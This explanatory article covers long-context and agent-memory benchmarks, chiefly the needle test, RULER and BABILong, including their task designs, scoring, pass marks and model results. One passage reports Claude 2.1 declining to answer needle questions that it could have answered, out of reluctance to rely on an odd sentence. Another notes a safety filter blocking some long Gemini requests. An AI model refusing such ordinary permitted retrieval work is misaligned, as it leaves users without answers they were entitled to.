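# Long-context and memory benchmarks for language-model agents: RULER, BABILong, LoCoMo, LongMemEval, and the gap between recalling a fact and using it

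## What these benchmarks test, and the needle-in-a-haystack test they grew from

A language model is a program that reads text and writes a continuation of it. A language-model agent is such a program working on someone's behalf. It answers requests, searches and runs code, and it may serve the same person for months. Long-context and memory benchmarks are fixed sets of test problems that measure whether a model or agent can use information it received long before it needs it, either hundreds of pages earlier in one input or weeks earlier in another conversation. Four benchmarks from 2024 became standard: RULER and BABILong for long inputs, and LoCoMo and LongMemEval for long conversations. In most of their problems, the model answers a question and the answer is checked. In 2026 a growing number of researchers argued that a system can answer such questions correctly and still fail to use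 what it has stored.

*Keep It InMind* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested xMemory, a system that keeps facts about its user between conversations, with a user who had once mentioned a tree-nut allergy. When asked about the allergy, xMemory answered correctly and added that the user had developed hives after eating trail mix. When asked for a macaron recipe for the weekend, it gave one with 110 grams of almond flour, which is made from a tree nut, and a mango filling to suit the user's "mango obsession". The system had evidently kept a note of the user's taste in fruit and used it unprompted, but the same reply did not mention the allergy.

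A test could check whether the system stored the allergy, whether it finds the allergy when needed, or whether the allergy changes what it does. A direct question, such as "What am I allergic to?", checks storage and a very easy form of retrieval, because the question nearly names the record. An indirect request, such as the one for macarons, checks all three, because the right answer depends on a fact that the request never mentions. An agent may fail an indirect request because the stored fact never reached the model (a retrieval failure) or because the model received the fact but did not act on it (an application failure). The macaron recipe looks like a retrieval failure. When the researchers put the allergy directly in the prompt of OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, the language model that wrote xMemory's answers, it opened with a warning about almond flour and offered nut-free meringue cookies instead.

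### How an assistant remembers, and how researchers score it

Models read text in tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word. The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can take in at once. Claude 2.1, which Anthropic released in November 2023, had a window of 200,000 tokens, or around 500 pages. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro reached a million tokens a few months later.

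A session is one separate conversation or work episode. The model loses its immediate context when a session ends, so if a user mentions an allergy on Monday, the model won't know about it in a new session on Thursday unless something outside the model stored it. A memory system is software that stores facts from past sessions and supplies some of them to the model later. xMemory, Mem0 and Zep are examples that often appear in experiments. Many memory systems use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which searches a store for passages similar to the query and adds the closest ones to the model's prompt. The search can find the note "I have a tree nut allergy" when the user asks about allergies, but it may miss the note when the user asks for macarons, which contain almonds, because that request doesn't resemble the note.

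Researchers can judge a memory system by comparing it with two reference conditions. The full-context baseline gives the model the whole history in its context window, with no memory system. The oracle condition gives it only the evidence it needs. *LongMemEval* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o both ways on chat histories of about 115,000 tokens. GPT-4o answered 60.6% of the questions correctly with the whole history and 87.0% with only the relevant sessions. The 26-point difference is roughly the accuracy lost by having to find the evidence among everything else. The model got the remaining 13% of questions wrong even with the relevant sessions, and no improvement in searching would fix those errors.

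Benchmarks also need a way to grade answers. "Tree nuts" and "almonds, cashews, that sort of thing" may both deserve credit, but a program that checks for an exact match would reject one of them. So researchers usually use an LLM judge, a second language model that reads the question, the reference answer and the reply, and decides whether the reply is correct. Wu and colleagues found that their judge agreed with human experts more than 97% of the time.

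*A Simple Yet Strong Baseline for Long-Term Conversational Memory of LLM Agents* (2025) compares a new method with a full-context model, a RAG baseline that cuts the dialogue into chunks of 4,096 tokens, and three existing memory systems. A small model, GPT-4o mini, grades everything three times. *From Relevant Memories to Sufficient Evidence* (2026) includes seven rival memory systems on LoCoMo, one of the two benchmarks in the 2025 paper, but uses Claude Opus 4.5 as the judge. The comparison within each paper is fair because one judge grades every system, but a difference of a few points between the two papers may come from the judge.

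### The passkey and the needle

The simplest way to test whether a model can use a long input is to hide something in it and ask for it back. Mohtashami and Jaggi did this in *Landmark Attention* (May 2023) to show that their method for picking out the relevant blocks of a long text let a small model, LLaMA 7B, handle inputs far longer than those it had trained on.

Mohtashami and Jaggi's prompt opens with a warning that important information is hidden in a lot of irrelevant text and that a quiz will follow. It then repeats a few filler sentences, including "The grass is green. The sky is blue. The sun is yellow." A line at a random position in the filler gives a pass key, a random number between 1 and 50,000, and the prompt ends by asking for it. Mohtashami and Jaggi counted a reply as correct if the first whole number in it was the key, and they averaged over 50 random keys. The ordinary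 LLaMA 7B found the key in inputs up to slightly more than 2,048 tokens, the length it had trained on, and failed completely beyond that. Their modified version still found it at around 32,000 tokens.

Six months later the developer Greg Kamradt gave the idea the form that made it famous. Kamradt (2023), in *Needle In A Haystack*, published the code, and the procedure takes only a few steps:

1. Take a long stretch of real prose (the haystack) and trim it to a chosen length. Kamradt used the essays of Paul Graham, a startup investor.
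2. Insert one unrelated sentence (the needle) at a chosen depth, say a quarter of the way down. Kamradt's needle recommended eating a sandwich in Dolores Park as the best thing to do in San Francisco.
3. Ask the model, "What is the most fun thing to do in San Francisco?"
4. Have another model grade the reply.
5. Repeat for every combination of length and depth, and colour the resulting grid from red to green.

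Kamradt ran the test on GPT-4 on 8 November 2023, at 15 lengths from 1,000 to 128,000 tokens and 15 depths. His slides, *LLM Context Length Testing*, show 100% accuracy in most of the grid, with lower accuracy at the longer lengths when the needle was between 10% and 50% of the way down. On 21 November he tested Claude 2.1 at 35 lengths, up to 200,000 tokens, and 35 depths. Its accuracy fell steadily as the input grew.

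*Long context prompting for Claude 2.1*, which Anthropic published in December 2023 after rerunning the test, attributes most of the failures to the model's reluctance to rely on an out-of-place sentence rather than to its memory. Claude 2.1 often replied that the essays gave no definitive answer about fun things to do in San Francisco. Anthropic had trained it to avoid claims that a document does not support, and a line about sandwiches in a book of startup essays looked like poor support. When Anthropic started Claude's reply with the words "Here is the most relevant sentence in the context:", the score rose from 27% to 98%. With the original prompt, Claude also found a sentence that belonged in the essays, about the day Yahoo's purchase of Graham's company was announced, wherever it was placed. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this explanation, but a 71-point gain from one added line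 is hard to explain if the model could not find the sentence. Kamradt's grid had measured both the model's ability to find a sentence and its willingness to rely on it.

The test spread anyway because its code was free and ran on models from several companies, and because it needs no human labelling, works at any length, and produces a picture that is easy to read. *RULER* (Hsieh, Sun and colleagues, 2024) lists AI21, xAI, Google and Anthropic among the developers that had used such tests to evaluate their long-context models. Some developers also used the test during training. According to *BABILong* (Kuratov, Bulatov and colleagues, 2024), Meta trained Llama 3.1 in six stages of increasing length, from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, and moved on to longer inputs only if the model kept its scores on short ones and solved the needle test.

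As developers selected for it, the needle test soon stopped distinguishing between models. Hsieh and colleagues gave 17 models the passkey test and a version of the needle test. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and LWM, an open model with 7 billion parameters, both scored 100% on each test at 128,000 tokens. At the same length, Gemini averaged 94.4% across RULER's thirteen tasks, which include those two, and LWM averaged 65.0%.

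A model can get a perfect score without connecting one part of the text with another. *LongHeads* (2024) describes a method that has the model attend to only about 2,000 tokens at a time, and the model still recovered the passkey every time from inputs of 128,000. Chroma, a company that sells a database for retrieval systems, describes the needle test as a simple lexical retrieval task, meaning that the model can succeed by matching words. For example, Kamradt's question and needle both contain "thing to do in San Francisco". Kuratov and colleagues criticise the original set-up for using the same needle at every length and position, so one odd sentence could affect all the scores. They also object to its default grader, GPT-3.5, a weak model by later standards, which scored replies from 1 to 10.

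They still regard it as a useful basic check, and researchers still use it as one. *On-Policy Attention Linearization* (September 2026) uses a 32,000-token prompt with the same filler text about green grass and blue sky, in which the model must find the "magic number" that belongs to a made-up name such as "luminous-ember". A new model design that fails this test has a serious fault, but passing it shows only a basic ability.

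### Why the text is synthetic

Some benchmarks use real documents and real questions about them, but people find it very hard to write and label good questions about very long texts. Kuratov and colleagues point out that two well-known collections, LongBench and L-Eval, stop at about 40,000 tokens, when models already accepted hundreds of thousands. A program can generate test items of any length. The researcher picks the length, the number of needles and the number of decoys, and can change one while holding the others fixed, so any drop in accuracy is due to that change.

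Generated items also come with their answers. The program that hid 8350860 in the text can store that number as the correct answer, and it can produce hundreds of new items at every length with almost no effort.

The third advantage matters most for a test of reading. A model may have learned the answer to a question about a famous novel during training, and could then answer it without using the copy in its context window. It can't have learned a number that a program has just picked at random. Kuratov and colleagues therefore call generated benchmarks immune to leakage into training data, but this is true only of the answers. A developer can still train a model on any number of similar puzzles, and Meta's use of the needle test comes close to doing so.

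The drawback of these tests is that they differ from real use. Hsieh and colleagues say they could not check whether scores on their synthetic tasks predict performance on realistic ones, and they advise against preferring RULER to more realistic tests. The difference can be large in needle tests. The passkey prompt includes a warning that something important is hidden in the text and that a quiz will follow, and its question repeats the words of the hidden line. Users don't provide these cues. Someone who mentions an allergy in passing does not say that it will matter for a recipe weeks later, and does not bring it up when asking for the recipe.

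The four benchmarks of 2024 go beyond the bare needle test, two with long inputs and two with long conversations. Hsieh and colleagues built RULER from thirteen synthetic tasks, at lengths from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens, that add tracing, counting and question answering to plain retrieval. Kuratov and colleagues built BABILong by scattering the facts of small reasoning puzzles, such as who went to which room, through the text of whole books, at lengths up to 10 million tokens. *Evaluating Very Long-Term Conversational Memory of LLM Agents* (Maharana, Lee and colleagues, 2024) introduced LoCoMo, which tests models on simulated conversations that average 16,000 tokens and span up to 32 sessions. Wu and colleagues wrote LongMemEval's 500 questions about what a user and a chat assistant told each other in earlier sessions, and kept the needle design by hiding the sessions that hold the evidence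 among unrelated ones.

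## RULER, April 2024: thirteen synthetic tasks at controlled lengths

By early 2024 developers were advertising context windows of 128,000, 200,000 or a million tokens, and they usually cited a perfect needle score as evidence that the window worked. Hsieh and colleagues at NVIDIA built RULER to measure how much of the window a model could use. RULER distinguishes a model's claimed length, the window its developer advertises, from its effective length, the longest input at which it still scores above a fixed pass mark.

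RULER uses tasks that most models do reasonably well on with 4,000 tokens of text, about ten pages. A program then lengthens the input to 8,000, 16,000, 32,000, 64,000 and 128,000 tokens without changing the question.

### Eight needle tasks

Eight of the thirteen tasks are needle tests. Each needle pairs a key with a value, as in "One of the special magic numbers for long-context is: 12345". The key here is "long-context" and the value is 12345. The question comes at the end of the input, names a key and asks for what goes with it. There are four variants:

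| Variant | Needles in the text | The question asks for | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single needle | long-context: 12345 | the number for long-context | 12345 |
| Many keys | long-context: 12345; large-model: 54321 | the number for long-context | 12345 |
| Many values | long-context: 12345; long-context: 54321 | all numbers for long-context | 12345 and 54321 |
| Many queries | long-context: 12345; large-model: 54321 | the numbers for both keys | 12345 and 54321 |

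The single-needle variant has three tasks: the passkey test with its repeated filler, the plain needle test with Paul Graham's essays, and a version in which the value is a 32-digit identifier instead of a 7-digit number. The many-keys variant also has three. The easiest adds three decoy needles to the essays. The other two replace the essays with decoys, so the model has to find the right key in a very long list of magic numbers and can't succeed by noticing a sentence that looks out of place. Of the last two tasks, one hides four values under one key and the other hides four keys with one value each. Both test whether the model returns all the values.

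### Tracing, counting and reading

The ninth task, variable tracking, can't be solved with one search. Suppose a program scatters these six lines, in this order, through pages of filler about green grass and blue sky:

1. X1 = 12345
2. Y1 = 54321
3. X2 = X1
4. Y2 = Y1
5. X3 = X2
6. Y3 = Y2

The question asks for every variable that holds 12345, and the right answer is X1, X2 and X3. A search for the number finds only X1. The model then has to search for X1 to find X2, and for X2 to find X3. The Y lines form a second chain with the same shape, and a model that collects lines of the right form without following the links will return some of them. Hsieh and colleagues meant the task as a minimal stand-in for following one person through a long text that refers to her by her name, her job and "she". The standard version has a single chain of five variables, but a researcher can add chains or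 links to make it harder.

Two tasks require the model to count. In common words extraction, the input is a numbered list in which ten words appear 30 times each and every other word appears three times, and the model must name the ten. Longer lists add only rare words, so the common ones fill 300 entries whether the list has 1,000 or 10,000.

In frequent words extraction the frequencies follow a curve, much as they do in ordinary language, where a few words are very common and most are rare. The word at rank k appears this many times:

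count(k) = N · k^(−α) / ζ(α)

N is the number of words in the text, and α sets how steeply the counts fall from one rank to the next. ζ(α) is the sum 1 + 1/2^α + 1/3^α + ..., which makes the counts add up to N. RULER uses α = 2, so ζ(α) is about 1.645, and a 10,000-word text has about 6,079 copies of the top word, 1,520 of the second, 675 of the third and 380 of the fourth. The top word is a string of dots that the prompt tells the model to ignore, so the model must name the three words at ranks two to four.

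The difficult part is telling the fourth-ranked word from the fifth, which appears about 243 times. The ratio of their counts is (5/4)^α, or 1.56 at α = 2. It doesn't depend on N, so a longer text gives the model more to read without bringing the ratio closer to 1. Lowering α to 1.5 reduces the ratio to 1.40.

The last two tasks use SQuAD and HotpotQA, existing collections of questions about short passages. The program mixes the passage containing the answer with others drawn at random from the same collection. A SQuAD question might ask when a bridge opened, and one document out of hundreds would give the year. A HotpotQA question needs two documents, such as one that names a film's director and another that says where he was born. These are the only two of the thirteen tasks that ask about real facts, so they are the only ones a model might answer from its training without reading the input.

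### Scoring and the pass mark

Hsieh and colleagues generate 500 examples for each task at each of the six lengths, or 39,000 prompts per model. They end each prompt with the opening words of the answer, such as "The special magic number for long-context mentioned in the provided text is", so that the model completes the sentence instead of refusing or explaining. Anthropic had used the same technique to raise Claude 2.1's needle-in-a-haystack score.

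Scoring uses no LLM judge. *Learning how to Forget* (2026), which generates its own tests with RULER's code, defines the score as the share of expected strings that appear anywhere in the reply, ignoring capitalization. In the example above, a reply of X1 and X2 scores two thirds. The rule does not penalize wrong extras, so a reply listing all six variables would get full marks.

A model's score at each length is the plain average of the thirteen tasks. Eight of them test needle retrieval, so a model can score well overall despite weakness elsewhere. GLM4, an open model with 9 billion parameters, averaged 83.1% at 128,000 tokens, but it scored 94.4% on retrieval and 49.7% on the two counting tasks. RULER gives one number per length, so it also doesn't show how deep in the text a model lost the needle, as Kamradt's grid did.

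The pass mark is 85.6%, the score of Llama2-7B, a small model Meta released in 2023, at 4,000 tokens. That was its entire context window, about ten pages of text. To pass at 64,000 tokens, a model has to score at least 85.6% at that length.

Hsieh and colleagues also rank the models by two weighted averages, because some people mostly use short inputs and others long ones. The "increasing" average gives the six lengths weights of 1 to 6, from shortest to longest, and the "decreasing" average reverses them. Qwen2, Alibaba's open 72-billion-parameter model, came fourth under the decreasing weights with 92.3% and ninth under the increasing ones with 79.6%. GLM4 came sixth under the decreasing weights and third under the increasing ones.

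### What the 2024 models could do

Hsieh and colleagues tested Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4 and 15 open models. GPT-4, Yi-34B and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 all scored above 99% on the plain needle test at 128,000 tokens, but across all thirteen tasks at that length GPT-4 averaged 81.2%, Yi 77.3% and Llama 66.6%. Only Gemini stayed above the pass mark at every length tested, while the other 16 models fell below it before they reached the length their makers claimed.

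According to the RULER paper's abstract, "only half" of the models perform satisfactorily at 32,000 tokens, although all have claimed context lengths of at least that. The published scores put the number at ten of 17.

As inputs grew longer, the larger Llama 3.1 model's scores fell more on some tasks than on others. At 4,000 tokens it scored 100% on retrieval and variable tracking and 99.9% on counting. At 128,000 it scored 78.9% on retrieval, 59.2% on variable tracking and 39.8% on counting. Larger models generally did better in the study, but the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 averaged 77.0% at 128,000 tokens, ten points more than the larger version. Training on long text did not guarantee a high score either. LWM, trained on inputs of up to a million tokens, scored below Llama2-7B even at 4,000, while Qwen2, trained on no more than 32,000, was among the best open models up to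 that length.

Hsieh and colleagues then studied the errors of Yi-34B, a model from the Chinese company 01.AI with a claimed context window of 200,000 tokens. They gave it harder versions of the tasks at lengths of up to 256,000 tokens.

On inputs longer than 128,000 tokens, the model sometimes stopped partway through a 32-digit identifier. When asked for all the values under one key, it often repeated one and left out others. Its score fell by about 15 points when the number of queries rose from one to eight. When the haystack consisted entirely of decoys, its score at 256,000 tokens fell by about 40 points. It often returned a value from near the right line, so it had found the right part of the text but not the exact key.

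Yi-34B also copied text from its prompt. The prompts for variable tracking and common words begin with one solved example. At 128,000 tokens, more than 80% of Yi-34B's output in the common-words task was copied from that example, which never happened on short inputs. When the researchers removed the example, the model copied the beginning of the input.

On the two question-answering tasks, Yi-34B's score fell towards what it got with no documents, and some of its answers matched the ones it had given without them. It had fallen back on what it learned in training. Mistral-7B did something similar in the common-words task, answering with "the", "an" and "a", which are common in English but were not the most common words in the list.

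### A different pass mark gives different lengths

The 85.6% threshold is a convention. Hsieh and colleagues don't argue that a model scoring 86% is useful and one scoring 85% isn't, but the threshold can make a large difference to a model's effective length. Gradient's version of Meta's Llama 3, with its window extended to a million tokens, scored 85.4% at 32,000 tokens. That is 0.2 points below the threshold, so its effective length is 16,000.

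Hsieh and colleagues use a second pass mark, 79.4%, for models without the extra training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. It is the untuned Llama2-7B's score at 4,000 tokens. The table applies the official mark, this second mark and a stricter 90% to the same published scores.

| Model | Claimed length | Effective length at 79.4% | At 85.6% (official) | At 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
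| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1M | 128K or more | 128K or more | 128K or more |
| GPT-4 | 128K | 128K | 64K | 32K |
| GLM4 (9B) | 1M | 128K or more | 64K | 16K |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 128K | 64K | 64K | 32K |
| Qwen2 (72B) | 128K | 64K | 32K | 32K |
| Yi (34B) | 200K | 64K | 32K | 16K |
| Gradient's Llama 3 (70B) | 1M | 64K | 16K | 16K |
| LWM (7B) | 1M | 4K | under 4K | under 4K |
| Models that pass at 32K, of 17 | | 11 | 10 | 6 |

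Lowering the threshold from 85.6% to 79.4% changes the effective length of 12 of the 17 models. GPT-4's effective length rises to the full context length its maker claims, and that of Gradient's model rises from 16,000 tokens to 64,000. The broad finding still holds, since LWM and Gradient's model fall far short of a million tokens at all three thresholds. But a statement such as "GPT-4 has an effective length of 64K" means little unless it includes the threshold.

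The appendix to the RULER paper also gives effective lengths for each group of tasks, and some are odd. Llama2-7B's score at 4,000 tokens again sets the threshold, which is 96.9% for retrieval and 49.7% for question answering. Yi-34B fails retrieval at 32,000 tokens with 95.1% but passes question answering at 128,000 with 59.9%. LWM, which fails overall at every length, passes question answering at 128,000 tokens with 52.6%. The threshold shows whether a model beats one small model from 2023, whose own scores vary widely between groups.

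### RULER scores in 2025 and 2026

The best models now score close to the maximum on RULER at 128,000 tokens. LLM Reference, a site that collects published benchmark results, lists scores for 36 models. The highest at that length is 96.8%, for NVIDIA's Nemotron-3-Super, followed by Jamba-1.5-large at 95.1% and MiniMax-Text-01 at 94.7%. Gemini 1.5 Pro had already scored 94.4% in 2024. Nemotron-3-Nano, a small model with 4 billion parameters, scores 91.0%, ten points more than GPT-4 did in the original study. These five models all exceed the official pass mark at 128,000 tokens, the longest length in the original test, so effective length no longer distinguishes them.

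Most of these figures come from the models' makers, whose settings differ. For instance, Alibaba's published results for two Qwen models use 20 examples per task, where Hsieh and colleagues used 500. If each answer is either right or wrong, a score near 90% on those 260 examples has a standard error of almost two points, compared with less than half a point on the original 6,500. A gap of two or three points between models on such a list may be due to chance.

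Longer inputs still spread the models out. SK Telecom's A.X K2 scores 97.5% at 4,000 tokens, 92.7% at 128,000 and 86.6% at 256,000. Wizwand's *Long-context Evaluation on RULER ultra-long context official (Context Length Sweep)* gives results up to two million tokens:

| Model | 128K | 512K | 1M | 2M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 96.0 | 86.9 | 80.3 | – |
| Qwen3-235B | 93.9 | 90.9 | 84.5 | – |
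| MiniCPM-SALA (9B) | 89.4 | 87.1 | 86.3 | 81.6 |
| Qwen3-30B | 89.1 | 78.4 | 72.8 | – |

Qwen3-Next leads MiniCPM-SALA by more than six points at 128,000 tokens but trails it by six at a million, so the 128,000-token scores are a poor guide to choosing between them for million-token inputs.

*RULERv2*, a 2025 successor, tests seven closed and 24 open models on tasks that start with simple retrieval and add a problem to solve using the retrieved information. Every model got worse as inputs grew, including those with million-token windows, and there was a notable gap between closed and open models. Models did better when they explicitly retrieved the relevant items before solving the problem than when they did both in one step. Even the best open models had trouble with plain retrieval and copying.

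Engineers also use RULER to test methods for processing long inputs with fewer computing resources. These methods usually let a model skip part of the text or discard part of what it has stored about it, and RULER shows whether recall suffers. *Dropping the Anchor* (2026) runs all thirteen tasks with 500 examples each at lengths from 16,000 to 128,000 tokens. Alibaba reports results for two Qwen models with full attention, in which the model weighs every earlier token, and with sparse attention, in which it weighs only some. The sparse version of both models scores about one point lower at 128,000 tokens. This is a good use of the test because only the method changes between runs.

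Comparisons between different models need more care. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) uses RULER at 4,000, 16,000 and 32,000 tokens and truncates the prompt for any model whose context window is too small. Such a model can still find a needle if it lies in the part the model was given, whereas in the 2024 table several models score zero beyond their windows.

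### What laboratories report now

Makers of open models, among them NVIDIA, SK Telecom and Alibaba, still publish RULER scores, but Anthropic has moved to other tests. Its *System Card* (2026), the long document it published in June about the new models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, has one long-context test, GraphWalks. GraphWalks fills the input with the connections of an artificial network and asks the model to trace routes through it, much as RULER's variable tracking asks it to follow chains. According to Agentpedia, Mythos 5 scored 91.1 on the route-tracing task at 256,000 tokens and 79.4 at a million, compared with 85.9 and 68.1 for the earlier Claude Opus 4.8. These are F1 scores, which fall when a model adds wrong answers to the right ones.

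By September, the long-context section of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reported results on ProgramBench and contained no synthetic tests. In ProgramBench, an agent gets a compiled program and its documentation and has to write code that behaves the same way. Fable 5.1 passed 87.6% of the hidden checks, compared with 86.3% for Fable 5 and 85.4% for Claude Opus 5. Anthropic says it chose ProgramBench because the agent's working record can grow to the full million-token window and the task is close to what customers do.

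When a model loses points on RULER between 4,000 and 128,000 tokens, length is the obvious cause. But an agent that fails to rebuild a program may have lost track of something it read 600,000 tokens earlier or may just have written bad code, and the score doesn't show which. The three scores also lie within 2.2 points of one another.

### Do the scores predict performance on real documents?

Hsieh and colleagues left open whether RULER scores predict performance on real tasks. *Uncertainty-gated selection for block-sparse attention* (2026) describes synthetic tests, including RULER, as not predictive of it. The paper cites HELMET, a collection of realistic long-input tasks that Yen and colleagues published in 2024. It still uses RULER's needle test, alongside questions about real documents, because the needle test's failures are easy to interpret. *Predicting Future Utility* (2026) pairs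 the two kinds of test for the same reason. *LongBench Pro* (2026), which is built on natural documents, treats RULER as a diagnostic of how much context a model can use.

*A Controllable Examination for Long-Context Language Models* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduces LongBioBench, a synthetic benchmark that hides one invented biography among many others. Across twelve models at 128,000 tokens, its scores had a correlation of 0.853 with HELMET's and 0.559 with RULER's, where 1 would mean that the scores rise and fall in perfect step. So a synthetic test can follow realistic ones fairly closely, and two synthetic tests can differ on which models do well.

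The figures are weaker evidence against RULER than they look. They compare LongBioBench with RULER and with HELMET, but they don't measure how well RULER tracks HELMET. The sample is only twelve models, so the 95% interval around 0.853 runs from about 0.55 to 0.96, which includes the 0.559. Yang and colleagues were also arguing for their own benchmark.

Their explanation is more persuasive, because they tested it. They found that models retrieve numbers much more easily than other information, and most of RULER's needles are numbers. They also found that a needle unrelated to the surrounding text is easier to find than one that fits in, and that the difference grows as the task gets harder. A magic number in an essay about startups is clearly unrelated to its surroundings. This objection applies less to RULER's two decoy-filled tasks, because every line looks like the needle, but a list of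 magic numbers still doesn't resemble a contract or a medical file.

Scores on real documents are much lower. *LooGLE v2* has 1,934 questions about legal, financial, game and code texts of 16,000 to two million tokens, and the best of ten models tested scored 59.2%. On *LongBench v2*, the best model that answered directly scored 50.1%, a model that reasoned at length first scored 57.7%, and human experts with 15 minutes per question scored 53.7%. These older results are weak evidence about the models of late 2026, and the human score shows that the *LongBench v2* questions are hard for reasons other than length. Still, the results show that a model can do very well on RULER and get many questions about long documents wrong.

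Part of the gap arises after retrieval. In LongBioBench, the best models scored over 85% on questions that only required finding facts in the biographies. No model averaged more than 66.5% on questions that also required a simple step with those facts, such as calculating the age difference between two people. The models could usually find both biographies but then got the subtraction or comparison wrong.

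## BABILong, June 2024: reasoning over facts scattered through books

BABILong tests whether models can use the facts they find, the step where the models in LongBioBench went wrong. Kuratov and colleagues released it two months after RULER. Its puzzles come from bAbI, a set of 20 toy reasoning tasks that Weston and colleagues at Facebook published in 2016 as a minimum requirement for any system meant to converse with people. A program simulates a few characters who walk between rooms and pick up, drop and hand over objects. It writes a short sentence for each event, such as "Mary traveled to the office", and then asks about the state of the simulation.

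### Hiding a story in a book

BABILong builds a long sample by inserting the sentences of one bAbI story, in their original order, between the sentences of a book, adding book sentences until the sample reaches the chosen length. The books come from PG19, a collection of Project Gutenberg texts published before 1919. In one sample, "Bill picked up the apple there" appears within a history of Japanese porcelain.

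Kuratov and colleagues supply ready-made sets from "0K", the story with no book text, up to 10 million tokens. A sample of 128,000 tokens has about 88,600 words. The public sets have 100 questions per task at each length, and a larger version has 1,000 at each length up to 128,000 tokens.

Most of the published results are for the first five tasks, QA1 to QA5. The last column gives the tested models' median accuracy on the stories without the surrounding book text.

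| Task | Sentences in the story | Sentences needed | Example question | Median with no book text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QA1 | 2–10 | 1 | Where is Mary? | 99% |
| QA2 | 2–68 | 2 | Where is the apple? | 64% |
| QA3 | 4–320 | 3 | Where was the football before the bathroom? | 38% |
| QA4 | 2 | 1 | What is south of the bathroom? | 55% |
| QA5 | 2–126 | 1 | What did Bill give to Fred? | 80% |

In the QA3 example, Sandra picks up a football in the office and carries it to the garden and then to the bathroom. Asked where the ball was before the bathroom, the model should answer the garden. To do so, it has to track who had the ball, where she went and in what order. The other 15 tasks include yes-or-no questions, counting, lists, negation, simple deduction and induction, relative size and finding a path between rooms.

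The prompt gives the rules (if someone has been in several places, use the latest) and a few worked examples, and puts the question after the long text. In one of the QA3 examples, the question is where the football was before the bedroom, but the sample answer mistakenly begins "Before the kitchen".

*Voltic* (2026), which tests a recurrent model on the shortest sets, describes the official scorer. The scorer converts the reply to lower case and checks whether the correct word appears before the first full stop. A model that works through the story in several sentences before answering could be marked wrong, unless the researcher passes only its final answer to the scorer.

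### Where is the milk?

RAG is the obvious way to handle an input as long as a book, and Kuratov and colleagues use a two-sentence example to show why it breaks down here. Suppose these sentences lie thousands of tokens apart:

1. Mary got the milk there.
2. Mary travelled to the hallway.

The question is "Where is the milk?" Mary took the milk with her, so the answer is the hallway.

A RAG system usually measures similarity by turning the question and every stored sentence into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. The first sentence mentions milk, so it ranks high. The second, about a person and a corridor, resembles the question no more than any other sentence about somebody walking somewhere, so the system misses it. The model then receives only the fact that Mary got the milk "there". A person would search for the milk and then for Mary, but basic RAG searches only once, using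 the question.

Finding every relevant sentence would still not be enough, because the answer also depends on their order. If a third sentence, "Mary travelled to the office," comes last, the milk is in the office. If it comes between the other two, the milk is in the hallway. The sentences' similarity to the question is the same in both cases, so a system that returns them ranked by similarity loses the order needed to answer. Even QA1 has this problem. "Mary moved to the office" and "Mary moved to the hallway" match "Where is Mary?" equally well, and only their order shows where she is now.

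Kuratov and colleagues tested GPT-4 with two kinds of retrieval. With 512-token chunks, its accuracy on QA1 dropped noticeably once the text passed 16,000 tokens. With single sentences, it answered about 60% of QA1 questions correctly at any length. Retrieving 20 sentences instead of five didn't help. On QA2 and QA3, accuracy fell below random guessing, which would get roughly one answer in six right.

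The BABILong paper used only 50 questions per length, so the 60% has a margin of about 14 points either way, and it states that the retrieval was not optimized. A system that kept sentences in their original order and searched a second time for "Mary" would probably do better. *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2026) found the same pattern with a retriever that matches words. On 200 BABILong questions, all three models it tested scored higher with the full text than with retrieved passages, although the confidence intervals overlap.

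### What the 2024 models could do

The main comparison covers 34 models, mostly popular open ones, with GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro for reference. Kuratov and colleagues call accuracy above 85% satisfactory and accuracy below 30% a complete failure, but note that other tasks may need different thresholds.

Only 23 of the 34 models reached 85% on at least one of QA1, QA2 and QA3, even with no book text. On QA1, most models stayed above 85% up to 4,000 tokens. GPT-4 and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 did so up to 16,000, and Gemini 1.5 Pro and the largest Qwen 2.5 up to 64,000. On QA2, only GPT-4 and Gemini reached 85% without book text, and both fell below it once book text was added. No model reached 80% on QA3.

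The paper's best-known result is the abstract's claim that popular models "effectively utilize only 10-20% of the context". The body of the paper gives a range of 5% to 50% for QA1, and the conclusion gives 5% to 25%. The percentage also depends heavily on the advertised window. GPT-4 handled 16,000 tokens successfully, which is 12.5% of its 128,000-token window. Gemini handled four times as much text, but its percentage is about half as high, because 64,000 tokens are only about 6% of a million-token window.

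Google's safety filter blocked up to 14% of the requests to Gemini as the texts grew longer, and the main chart counts only the requests that got a reply.

### Length and reasoning are mixed together

A low score at 64,000 tokens could mean that the model lost the facts in the book, or that it could not solve the puzzle even without the surrounding text. Many models did poorly when given only the story, with median scores of 38% on QA3 and 55% on QA4. A QA4 story has only two sentences, which name three rooms. The question names one of those rooms, so guessing between the other two would be right half the time.

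Comparing a model with its own score on the bare stories is more informative. Bulatov, Kuratov and Burtsev, in *Mastering Long-Context Multi-Task Reasoning With Transformers and Recurrent Memory*, report that GPT-4 averaged 87% over the first five tasks with no book text, 64% at 16,000 tokens and 36% at 128,000. Spreading the same kinds of puzzles through a long book lowered its average by 51 points.

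This comparison is flawed at the short end because, as *Voltic* points out, the sets for different lengths don't all contain the same questions. A bare QA3 story can take 1,252 tokens with its prompt, while samples in the 1K set have at most 1,057, so the longest stories can't be in that set. A model might therefore do better at 1K than at 0K just because the stories are shorter. The problem should disappear at 16,000 tokens, where even a 320-sentence story fits easily, so it can't explain GPT-4's drop from 64% to 36%.

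Kuratov and colleagues also compared their scores with those on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge with short questions. Averaged over lengths up to 128,000 tokens, the correlation with MMLU scores was 0.928 for RULER and 0.435 for BABILong. BABILong's correlation was high for the stories without added text and fell as the texts grew. They take this as a sign that BABILong detects differences in how models handle length. That may be right, but many models were close to guessing on the long texts, and scores bunched near the bottom would stop correlating with MMLU whatever the cause.

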